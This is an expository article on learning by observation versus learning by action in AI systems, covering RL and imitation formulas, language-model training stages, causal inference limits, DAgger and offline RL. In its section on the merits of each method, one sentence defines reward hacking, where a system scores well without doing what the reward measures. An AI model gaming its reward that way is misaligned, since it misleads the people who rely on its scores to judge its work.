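# Learning by Observation and Learning by Action in AI Systems

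## Learning by watching and learning by acting

Learning by observation, also called passive learning, means learning from data that the learner's own actions did not produce, such as text, video or a record of someone else doing a task. Learning by action, also called active or interactive learning, means learning from the results of what the learner does. The makers of today's large AI systems use both, usually in an order they fix beforehand. Researchers disagree about how much a system can learn from each.

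Suppose someone has to use an unfamiliar espresso machine. She can watch a video of a barista using it. The video shows which buttons the barista pressed and what came out, but not what happens when somebody opens the steam valve too early, unless the barista did that. Or she can press the buttons herself and find out about the steam valve fairly soon, though she will waste some beans and may burn her hand. Most people do a bit of both and switch without thinking about it. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make the same point about a toddler with a new toy. They propose giving AI systems meta-control, a process that decides which way of learning or acting a system uses at a given moment.

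### Two formulas

Dupoux and colleagues write learning by observation as fitting a predictive model to given data. Somebody supplies a collection of data, D, and a procedure that splits each item into an input and a target: the start of a sentence and its next word, say, or a photograph with a hole in it and the missing patch. The model f has adjustable numbers θ, its weights, and training searches for the weights that

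minimise E[ L( f_θ(input), target ) ], with items drawn from D.

L is the loss, a number that grows with the error of a guess, and E stands for the average. The goal is to find the weights that make the model's guesses about the data least wrong on average. If the data are video and the target is the next frame, the result is a world model, a learned model that predicts what happens next, often given an action.

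Learning by action needs more vocabulary. At each step t the agent finds the world in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The world moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward r. The rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, usually a neural network, is its policy, π. The aim is the policy that

maximises J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

the expected sum of rewards, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning (RL) pursues this aim by making well-rewarded actions more likely.

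The important difference between the formulas is in the E. It is an average over a fixed collection for the observer but over whatever happens when the agent follows π, so changing the agent's policy changes its data. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) make this explicit in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* by writing the probability of a whole run as a product of the policy's choices and the world's responses. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that this makes learning circular. An agent with an untrained policy has received few rewards, and if it sticks to the actions it already rates highly, it will never reach the places with better rewards. It has to explore by trying actions that look worse.

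In a language model, the two kinds of learning are surprisingly similar, because both adjust the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares them, treating the question plus the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains the model to reproduce example answers, raises the probability of every token in an answer somebody else supplied. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses an answer the model wrote itself, and raises or lowers the probability of its tokens depending on how well the answer scored.

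### Who chooses, who sees, and what changes

Calling a learner "passive" can mean that it does not choose its data, that it never sees the results of its own actions, or that its weights stay fixed during use. A system can be passive in one of these respects and active in another.

*On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) puts all learners on one scale, from no control over the data they observe to complete control. A learner with no control can only wait for the observations to cover what matters, which may take prohibitively long. The paper's example of complete control is the game of twenty questions, where twenty answers can separate about a million possibilities if each question halves those that remain. Choosing data is different from acting on the world, however. A program that picks which encyclopaedia article to read next controls its data, but none of its outputs has a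 consequence it could learn from. Conversely, a language model in RL mostly works on tasks that its developers picked, but it gets feedback on its own attempts.

Imitation learning and RL differ in whether the learner sees the results of its own actions. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the policy predicts which action the expert took in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that offline RL also learns from a fixed record, but one that contains rewards, so it can make use of a mediocre performer's record. Neither method can try an action that is missing from the record, so both depend heavily on the data's coverage of the situations and actions that the learner will meet when it acts.

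Whether a system's weights change is a separate question, because a model can adapt to material in its input while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) describes two ways of running the same frozen model. It can receive a ready-made record of actions and rewards, or it can start with an empty input, choose an action, see the reward, add both to its input and choose again. The second way is learning by action in every sense except that the weights don't change.

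| Method | Who chooses the data? | Does the learner see the results of its own actions? | Do its weights change during use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (predicting the next token of a large body of text) | The developers | No | No |
| SFT | The developers, and whoever wrote the answers | No | No |
| Imitation learning | The expert, by acting | No, only what the expert did | No |
| Offline RL | Whoever acted while the record was running | No, only the results of the recorded actions | No |
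| RL | Developers pick the tasks; the learner's attempts supply the rest | Yes | Usually not: they change in training, then stay fixed |
| In-context learning | The user, or the model itself if it acts | Only if it acts and the outcome enters its input | No |
| Learning after release (any lasting change in behaviour that comes from use) | Users, and the system through its own behaviour | Often, depending on what the developer feeds back | Yes, or else a stored memory changes and the weights do not |

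### The making of a language model

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open language models stage by stage, in detail that developers rarely publish. The largest has 375 billion parameters, or weights.

It began with pretraining, the plainest form of learning by observation, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data were generated by the team's own pipelines rather than written by people. Mid-training continued the same next-token prediction on 1.9 trillion more carefully selected tokens, which included longer documents and records of AI agents using tools. The model was in effect watching other agents act, and it picked up their faults. In the team's early runs, many of these records contained undeclared or misnamed tools, and the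 resulting model often made up tool calls.

The model started to act only after this. The team trained five copies by RL, one each for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Depending on the subject, a copy worked in a sandboxed computer, with a search engine or with a simulated user, and an automatic check or another language model scored the outcome. The copy made between 8 and 128 attempts at each task, and the training compared them with one another. If one attempt in four succeeds and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the update makes the successful attempt more likely and the failures less likely. When all attempts got the same score, there was nothing to compare, and the training discarded them. The update also skipped every token that came from the environment,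 so this stage taught the model to write better search queries but not to predict what the search engine would return.

Some of the effects came fast. At the start of RL, 32.2% of the knowledge-work copy's runs contained at least one invalid tool call. That share fell to 0.10%, with almost all of the drop in the first 30 updates. The tool-use copy made hardly any such errors to begin with, because the base model already handled its interface correctly. The knowledge-work copy's high initial error rate therefore reflects a gap in one kind of observed data, not a general inability to learn the format from observation.

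The team then merged the five copies by combining their weights, which takes minutes, and returned to learning by observation, with SFT on 330 billion tokens of task runs generated mostly by two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. This took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 for RL. Two mid-sized models in the family had no RL stage at all. *K2-Horizon* reports that one of them performs nearly as well as the other while using about a seventh as many parameters for each token, and that the family is competitive with open models of similar size on agent tasks. These results suggest that a model can learn to be an agent without acting itself, although the records these two learned from came from models that were acting in those environments.

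Other developers arrange the stages differently. *Olmo 3* (2025), another fully open project, describes a similar start, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and only 100 billion of mid-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes SFT followed by RL for each specialist, then on-policy distillation, in which a single student model generates text and the specialists supply the probabilities they would have given each token. The student's own behaviour provides the data, but the feedback comes from teachers rather than from consequences in the world, so this step falls between the two kinds of learning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, imitation usually comes before reinforcement, but the recipes often repeat these stages. DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, went through SFT, RL, SFT on the RL model's best outputs, and RL again. The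 sequence is now much more complicated than Dupoux and colleagues' description of one huge phase of prediction followed by a disconnected phase of RL, though they are right that engineers, not the model, decide when to switch.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights at release. The model can still learn in context, within a conversation, but Dupoux and colleagues write that deployed models otherwise "learn essentially nothing". People do the learning instead. The K2 team, for example, expects comments from users to prompt the next round of training. Updating the weights during use would risk catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new.

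### Two meanings of "online"

In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues call RL online because it generates its data during training, and pretraining and SFT offline because their data exist beforehand. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, instead uses "online" for a model that keeps improving from its use after release. Under this definition, even RL in a simulated environment is offline, because it ends before the product ships. The RL stage of the K2 models can therefore correctly be called online under the textbook's definition and offline under the paper's.

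On-policy data come from the current version of the model in training, and data from any other source are off-policy. Off-policy learning differs from offline learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that an off-policy method can learn from anyone's data but often keeps collecting more, while offline RL never does. In practice, whether data are on-policy is a matter of degree. Long agent tasks finish at different times, so to avoid idle machines the K2 team updated the model's weights while some tasks were still running. A single run could therefore contain tokens from several successive versions of the model. The team weighted each token to correct for this, and dropped runs with any token from a version more than five updates old.

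Both meanings of "online" apply to a few products. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer on the responses of actual users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests for regressions and ships the new version, as often as every five hours. Because the cycle is so short, the data is almost entirely on-policy. For its code-completion model, Tab, Cursor reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and gather data for the next step. Cursor has to release each new version to get fresh training data, since only real users can show how they react to it.

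### What each is supposed to be good for

The usual argument for learning by observation is scale. Recorded data are plentiful, and Dupoux and colleagues say that learning from them produces abstract representations that carry over to new tasks. *Learning Predictive Models From Observation and Interaction* (2019) argues that interaction data are usually more expensive and harder to collect than recordings, given how much human activity is already on the internet. Levine and colleagues add that interaction can be dangerous in driving or medicine. Critics say that a system that only observes cannot choose which data it needs next, learns nothing connected to what it can do, and confuses correlation with causation. Intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take, would address the last problem.

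Learning by action is said to supply what observation lacks, because it ties learning to consequences and can find solutions that nobody has recorded. It also produces new data, which matters more now that pretraining has, as van Duijn and colleagues put it, used almost the entire internet. They also mention a more modest advantage, which is that it is typically easier to tell whether an answer is good than to write a good one. The standard criticisms are that learning by action needs enormous numbers of attempts, works poorly when there are very many possible actions, and depends on a well-specified reward. A flawed reward can lead to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

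Some of these claims may hold only for particular methods or data. The criticism about causation is probably the most serious one against observation, but *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) disputes it. The paper argues that an agent trained only on recorded behaviour can learn a strategy for experimenting, then use it to work out causes once it can intervene.

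## What observation cannot reveal about cause and effect

The complaint that a passive learner confuses correlation with causation can be stated exactly, as a small example shows. A machine has a lamp and a pump, and somebody has kept a log of both for years. The variable X is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, and Y does the same for the pump. Each variable is 1 half the time, and the two agree in 90% of the entries. Both are on in 45% of entries and both are off in another 45%. Only the lamp is on in 5%, and only the pump is on in the remaining 5%.

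Different machines could produce this log. The lamp might go on and off at random, with a light sensor that makes the pump copy it nine times out of ten. The wiring might instead run the other way, so that the lamp copies the pump. Or a hidden timer might run the pump, while the lamp copies the timer nine times out of ten. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) traces the general point to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: if two things are statistically dependent, either may cause the other, or something unobserved may cause both.

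Now suppose someone intervenes and switches the lamp on. In causal theory, do(X = 1) means that someone has switched the lamp on, rather than merely found it on.

| What is inside the machine | Pump running when the log shows the lamp on | Pump running after somebody switches the lamp on | Lamp on after somebody starts the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp drives the pump | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The pump drives the lamp | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
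| A hidden timer drives both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A longer log would not settle whether the pump runs with probability 0.9 or 0.5 after someone switches the lamp on. A model could learn the log perfectly and predict the pump from the lamp as accurately as possible, and both answers would still fit. The log does narrow the range a little. The lamp was already on in half the entries, and the pump ran in 90% of those, which contributes 0.45 to the probability. The log doesn't show what the pump would have done in the other half if the lamp had been on, so those entries contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. If a sensor and a timer may both be at work, the probability can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95.

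### When the data do show direction

With three variables, observation can sometimes reveal more about causal direction than it can with two. Suppose two people each have a button that rings the same bell, and they press independently. In a full log of presses and rings, knowing whether one person pressed doesn't help predict whether the other did. But among the entries where the bell rang, if the first person did not press, the second must have. This pattern suggests that both buttons cause the bell to ring. In a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, the two arrows would meet at the bell. This arrangement is called a v-structure if no arrow joins the two causes.

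A chain, A → B → C, leaves a different pattern: A and C are related, but the relation vanishes once B is held fixed. A fork, A ← B → C, leaves the same pattern as the chain. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), which tests language models on such problems, gives the general rule. Two graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same statistical independences, exactly when they have the same connections (ignoring direction) and the same v-structures. Without further assumptions, an observer can find the class of equivalent graphs but not the right graph within it. Even finding the class requires that the data include every common cause and that no influences cancel out exactly.

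### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three layers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches these to seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as what a doctor can learn about a disease from a symptom. Doing covers questions such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Imagining covers questions such as whether the aspirin stopped the headache, which depends on what would have happened without it. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) illustrates doing with a shop that wants to double a price. The shop cannot predict what will happen from its sales data alone, because customers will react to the change.

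Bareinboim and colleagues start from a full list of mechanisms, each of which computes one variable from its causes and some background randomness. This list determines the answers at all three layers, and the answers at a higher layer determine those at the layers below it. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that, for almost all such lists, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions at higher layers open. Exceptions exist, but the chance of getting one by drawing the mechanisms' parameters at random is zero. More data from the same layer, or more computing power, would not answer the open questions.

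The theorem also limits learning by action. Experiments answer questions about doing, but they generally leave questions about imagining open because nobody can treat and not treat the same patient at once, as *Causal programming* (2018) notes. Suppose half the patients given a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and prevent everyone else from recovering. The trial results would be the same in either case, however many patients took part.

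### How many experiments it takes

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows how many experiments a learner needs to find the whole causal graph of N variables. The result assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, no selection bias, and enough data in each experiment to reveal the true statistical relations.

Randomising a variable removes every arrow into it in the causal graph, because chance now sets its value, but leaves the arrows out of it intact. Randomising only one variable in a pair therefore shows whether it influences the other. If neither is randomised, the data show whether the two are connected, and if both are, the data show nothing about the pair.

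An experimenter who can randomise only one variable at a time needs N − 1 experiments in the worst case to work out the causal relations among N variables, where N is more than two. If the experimenter can randomise many at once, the number falls to log₂ N, rounded down, plus one. For 1,000 variables, this reduces the number of experiments from 999 to 10.

Randomising several variables at once reduces the number of experiments needed. Eight variables, for example, can be numbered from 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises only one of the two variables. Variable 111 is randomised in all three experiments, so they cannot reveal which variables affect it.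 A fourth round, in which the experimenter only observes, fills this gap.

So observation is useful even in an optimal set of experiments, because it can show which variables are connected, while interventions show the direction of each connection. But this depends on the assumption about hidden causes. Someone who read the lamp-and-pump log and then switched only the lamp could not tell whether the pump drives the lamp or a timer drives both.

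### Getting causes out of observed data

The hierarchy theorem concerns data alone. People usually know something beyond the data, and *Causal Inference* (2025), a review, describes all of causal inference as needing assumptions beyond those required for ordinary statistical association.

Richens and Everitt (2024) acknowledge in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, citing earlier work by Hoyer and colleagues, that assumptions about noise can reveal the direction of causation even between two variables. For example, if X is the result of one die roll and Y is the sum of X and a second roll, then Y is equally likely to take any of six values, whatever X is. But the spread of X depends on Y. If Y is 2, X must be 1, but if Y is 7, X can be any number from 1 to 6. A learner that assumes an effect is its cause plus independent noise can therefore conclude that X is the cause. This method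 fails for the lamp and pump because their relationship looks the same in both directions.

A hidden cause is also less of a problem once somebody records it. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, lists adjustment among the standard ways to estimate the effect of an intervention from observational data. The formula is

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = 1, H = h) P(H = h),

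where the sum runs over the values of the common cause H. Suppose the log also showed the timer. Whenever the timer was on, the pump ran whether or not the lamp was lit; whenever it was off, the pump never ran. The sum is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, the correct answer for that machine, and nobody had to touch the lamp. But the learner has to know that the timer is a common cause and that there is no other.

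A passive learner can answer questions about doing if its data contain suitable interventions by others, as in natural experiments. Suppose that for one month a technician drew lots each morning to decide whether the lamp would be on. Anyone who reads that month's log and knows about the lots can learn as much from it as the technician did. Pearl's layers depend on whether somebody intervened, and that somebody need not be the learner.

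This matters particularly for language models because people write about their experiments. Cooper and Velasquez argue that pretraining text is full of causal claims, so a language model starts with rough expectations about what affects what. They use these expectations as a starting point for choosing experiments. A model that has read thousands of clinical trial reports has a great deal of second-hand information about interventions, and recorded experiments may even teach a learner how to run its own. But the text covers only what somebody has tried and written up, including mistakes, so it doesn't help with a machine that nobody has described.

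### The kernel obstruction theorem

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning, in-context learning and direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) cannot reliably distinguish causal graphs that produce similar data, however large the model or its training set. The limit would apply even to graphs that are not Markov equivalent, which an ordinary statistical algorithm can tell apart given enough data.

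Their theorem covers systems that score a candidate answer by a weighted sum of features. The features φ, a list of numbers describing the question and the answer together, are fixed, and training sets only the weights w. The length of w as a vector is at most B, and the length of φ is at most κ. If the feature vectors of two answers have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, then

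difference in scores ≤ B κ √(2δ).

With B = 10, κ = 1 and δ = 0.0002, the scores can differ by at most 0.2, because limited weights applied to nearly identical features give nearly identical sums. Roy and Parbhoo argue that as graphs grow, the written answers being compared share more of their text, so δ shrinks towards zero. One step of their proof also requires the two feature vectors to have the same length. Vectors that point the same way but differ in length have δ = 0, yet a weighted sum can still give them different scores.

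The most important assumption is that the features stay fixed, as in what theorists call lazy training, where a network's weights move so little that its internal representations hardly change. Networks can also learn new features during training, and Roy and Parbhoo leave open whether that would remove the obstruction. Their results table includes a fine-tuned model that scores 92.0 out of 100 on graphs of up to six variables, though they find that fine-tuned models do much worse on larger graphs.

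Without its title, I would not read the theorem as a result about causation. The similarity it relies on comes from shared wording, so the same bound would apply to any question whose answer depends on a few words in a long text. Its main illustration is also mistaken. A chain and a fork are Markov equivalent, so no method could distinguish them by observation alone, but Roy and Parbhoo present them as not equivalent. The "interventions" in their proposed remedy are yes-or-no questions to a frozen language model about what would happen if somebody set a variable. Nobody actually sets a variable, so the method collects no new data. The better scores they report are evidence for splitting a hard question into easier ones, not for learning by action.

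### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

A better-founded problem arises when a model that has learned by observation begins to act. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. For example, suppose an expert who knows which of two doors hides a prize opens the right one every time, and a model learns from recordings of this. The recordings show which door the expert opened and that the prize was there, but not what the expert knew.

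As a predictor the model is faultless. Before the expert moves, it gives each door a probability of one half. Once the expert picks door 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there:

P(prize at 1 | pick 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

Now the model has to choose. With no information about where the prize is, it picks at random, say door 1. If it then applies the same formula to its own pick as it did to the expert's, it calculates a 100% chance that the prize is behind door 1, when the actual chance is 50%.

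Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions. Unlike the expert's pick, the model's did not depend on where the prize was, so the model should drop the factor for how likely the pick was under each location. This gives P(prize at 1 | do(pick 1)) = ½. The model can still learn from what it finds behind the door. As they write, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". Ordinary RL avoids the mistake because it does not treat the agent's choice of action as evidence about the world.

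Opening a door would soon correct the delusion, but in noisier tasks it can persist despite a lot of contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues also tried a game with five slot machines, where the best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a model confuses its own picks with the expert's, each pick multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is the best, compared with any given rival, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay out multiplies those odds by only 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Together, a pick and a failure double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in a machine even when it loses. In one run of 20 rounds, it chose the same wrong machine 19 times and won five times. It settled mainly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs shown, whereas a model that treated its picks as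 interventions came to favour the best machine in all three.

This correction requires a model of what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues train a network to make it by letting the learner act and then having the expert reveal what the right action would have been. The learner's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, while its own action goes into the history. This method needs an expert available during training, because the rest of a recording no longer applies once the learner acts differently from the recorded expert. Another recording that begins with the learner's action may not be a valid substitute, since it may come from a situation where the prize was elsewhere. Even a record of every possible sequence would not solve this without assumptions about the hidden information, and Ortega and colleagues left the problem open.

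The same thing can happen to a language model, because its own earlier sentences become part of its input. If it guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may then treat that guess as information about the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect this to do little harm in the many tasks where the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent which performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. They mean that anyone who knows the agent's choices under all these changes can reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities. The proof mixes interventions in varying proportions and finds the points at which the agent's best choice changes. If the agent performs slightly worse than the optimum, the error in the reconstructed probabilities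 grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To judge their risks well without first experimenting on them, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed and can handle interventions on every relevant variable. It covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as diagnosis, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend further.

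The theorem implies that the training data and any built-in assumptions must together be enough to identify the causal model, but it does not require the agent to have learned by acting. If an agent had only the original log, no training method could make it reliable under every change to the lamp and pump.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that do affect their environment. Their agent can pursue many goals, each made of up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices alone, one can recover the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

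√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals, making a transition happen at most k times in n attempts or making it happen more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals indicates how likely it takes the transition to be. For a perfect agent and a transition with probability P = 0.5, the error in this estimate is at most 0.1 when n = 51. The method fails for an agent that pursues only immediate, one-step goals, and Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal without a world model.

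An experiment tested the idea in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. The training data came from randomly chosen actions, so the agents learned the consequences of actions from a record of interventions rather than from pursuing their own goals.

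Such a world model contains less causal knowledge than the one in the earlier theorem. It predicts how an action will change the whole state, but generally does not show which of two variables within the state causes the other. An agent can therefore handle new goals in a familiar environment without knowing enough to handle changes to the environment itself.

Both theorems assume a guaranteed level of performance, and the second also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes these conditions. The agent may randomise, and it needs only good average performance over a suitable set of test goals. The result is weaker when the agent sees only part of the state. The agent must then keep a memory that distinguishes histories with different likely futures, but the hidden workings of the environment cannot in general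 be recovered. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the model recovered in the fully visible case can be used to answer questions about doing. Questions about imagining generally stay open even when the agent is optimal on every test goal, because two environments can respond identically to each action taken separately and still differ in what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise.

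## How much data and error each way of learning costs

Even when a record contains enough information to learn a task in principle, learning by watching and learning by acting can differ enormously in how much data they need and how many mistakes remain afterward, and neither is always better.

### Why an imitator's mistakes compound

Suppose a policy learns to steer a car by behaviour cloning from recordings of a good driver. On the recorded stretches of road, it picks the driver's action 99.9% of the time. Sooner or later it steers slightly wrong and the car drifts towards the verge. The driver never let that happen, so the recordings contain no example of how to get back. The policy is now more likely to make a second mistake, which takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

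Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a worst-case bound for this, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the learner's average error rate in the situations the expert meets, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The chance of at least one mistake in a run is at most Tε. The worst that can follow is a cost of 1 at every step, or T in total. So

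extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.1 and the damage is at most 100, so the expected damage is at most 10. Doubling the length of the task quadruples this bound.

No proof can improve this bound in general. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each output becomes the next input. A predictor that errs once in a thousand times when given the correct previous output can make an average of about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps when it relies on its own outputs, compared with 0.1 if errors did not spread. After one error, the outputs stay wrong until a second error happens to correct them.

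### Asking the expert about one's own mistakes

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a policy to copy the recorded actions.
2. The learner runs this policy and records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert says what it would have done in each of them.
4. The learner adds these answers to its dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and returns to step 2. After the last round, it keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

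In the early rounds, the expert can control the system part of the time, because a bad policy acting alone would collect data from many situations that a better policy will never reach.

The new bound depends on u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It comes from comparing a run that the expert controls throughout with runs in which the learner controls the first step, then the first two, and so on up to all T. Each additional step the learner controls adds at most u times the chance that it disagrees with the expert at that step. With an error rate of ε, the extra cost over T steps is therefore at most uTε. If u is 1, an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps gives a bound of 0.1 instead of 10.

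The comparison flatters DAgger somewhat. In the first bound ε is the error rate in the expert's situations, but in the second it is the error rate in the learner's own, which may be more varied and harder to get right. DAgger also needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and its full guarantee adds a constant to the bound. And u is small only if the expert can recover. No driver can rescue a car that has gone off a cliff, and in tasks like that u can be as large as T, which brings back the quadratic bound. Still, DAgger outperformed earlier imitation methods in a racing game and in *Super Mario Bros.*

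### When plain imitation is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the apparent disadvantage of learning from recordings alone, compared with learning with an expert at hand, came from the way these bounds were derived. The old bound for learning from recordings has two factors of T. One, which Foster and colleagues remove, comes from adding up the chances of a mistake at each step. The other comes from the damage a mistake can do.

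They train the policy with the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard loss for language models. It adds up −log of the probability that the policy gave to each of the expert's actions. Minimising this sum fits the probability of whole runs, so it directly limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. If the expert never chooses at random, that chance is the same on the expert's runs as on the learner's, because in both cases it is the chance of leaving the expert's path. Success on the recordings therefore carries over to the learner's own runs without amplification. With n demonstrations,

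shortfall ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can represent, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a million policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations limit the shortfall to a tenth of R, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R itself grows with the length of the run, and so does the shortfall, but only linearly. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on this for every set of policies, even when mistakes are easy to recover from.

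The result holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. The learner must also use the same weights at every step, since otherwise the number of possible policies grows very quickly with the length of the run. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, although in the worst case interaction doesn't help with this either.

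Longer runs did not significantly increase the imitator's shortfall in experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *Beamrider*, but they did in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this increase to the expert's policy, which becomes more complex as the sequences get longer.

They still expect interaction to help in practice, and they construct cases where it does. In one, the expert's first move follows an extremely complicated rule, but the second move is simple and can make up for a wrong first one. An offline imitator has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can skip it and learn the correction.

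### Why offline RL overrates what it has not seen

Offline RL is prone to a different kind of error. Many methods estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Q-learning, the classic example, moves each estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The trouble comes from taking the maximum. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, and the learner will take this for the value of the next state.

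The errors shrink if the record contains many examples of all ten actions. If an action is missing from the record, the network can only extrapolate its value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the resulting overestimate spreads backwards from that state to the states that lead to it. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) explains that neural networks can make this worse because they tend to give similar actions similar values, so raising the estimate for one action may also raise the overestimate that caused the increase.

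An agent that acts would try the overrated action, get less reward than expected and lower its estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) notes that overestimation can even help such an agent by leading it to places it knows little about. Offline, the agent can't try the action, so nothing corrects the error. Fujimoto and colleagues gave a standard RL algorithm a million recorded steps from a trained agent controlling a simulated hopping robot. The algorithm soon preferred actions that the trained agent did not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. In another test, a passive agent did worse in every trial than the agent collecting the data, although both trained on the same record.

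The usual measure of coverage divides how often a policy takes an action in a given state by how often that combination appears in the record. If a combination makes up 10% of the policy's behavior but 0.1% of the record, the ratio is 100. The largest such ratio is called the concentrability coefficient, and many guarantees for offline RL hold only if it is small. It is infinite if the policy ever produces a combination that the record lacks.

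### When a fixed record needs exponentially more data

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, show that a weaker kind of coverage can be insufficient even when the learner knows how to generalise from one state to another. They assume that d known features describe each state and action, that the value of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of these features, and that the record covers all d feature directions equally well. This would be plenty for a one-step prediction problem, but over H steps, even estimating the value of a given policy can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples.

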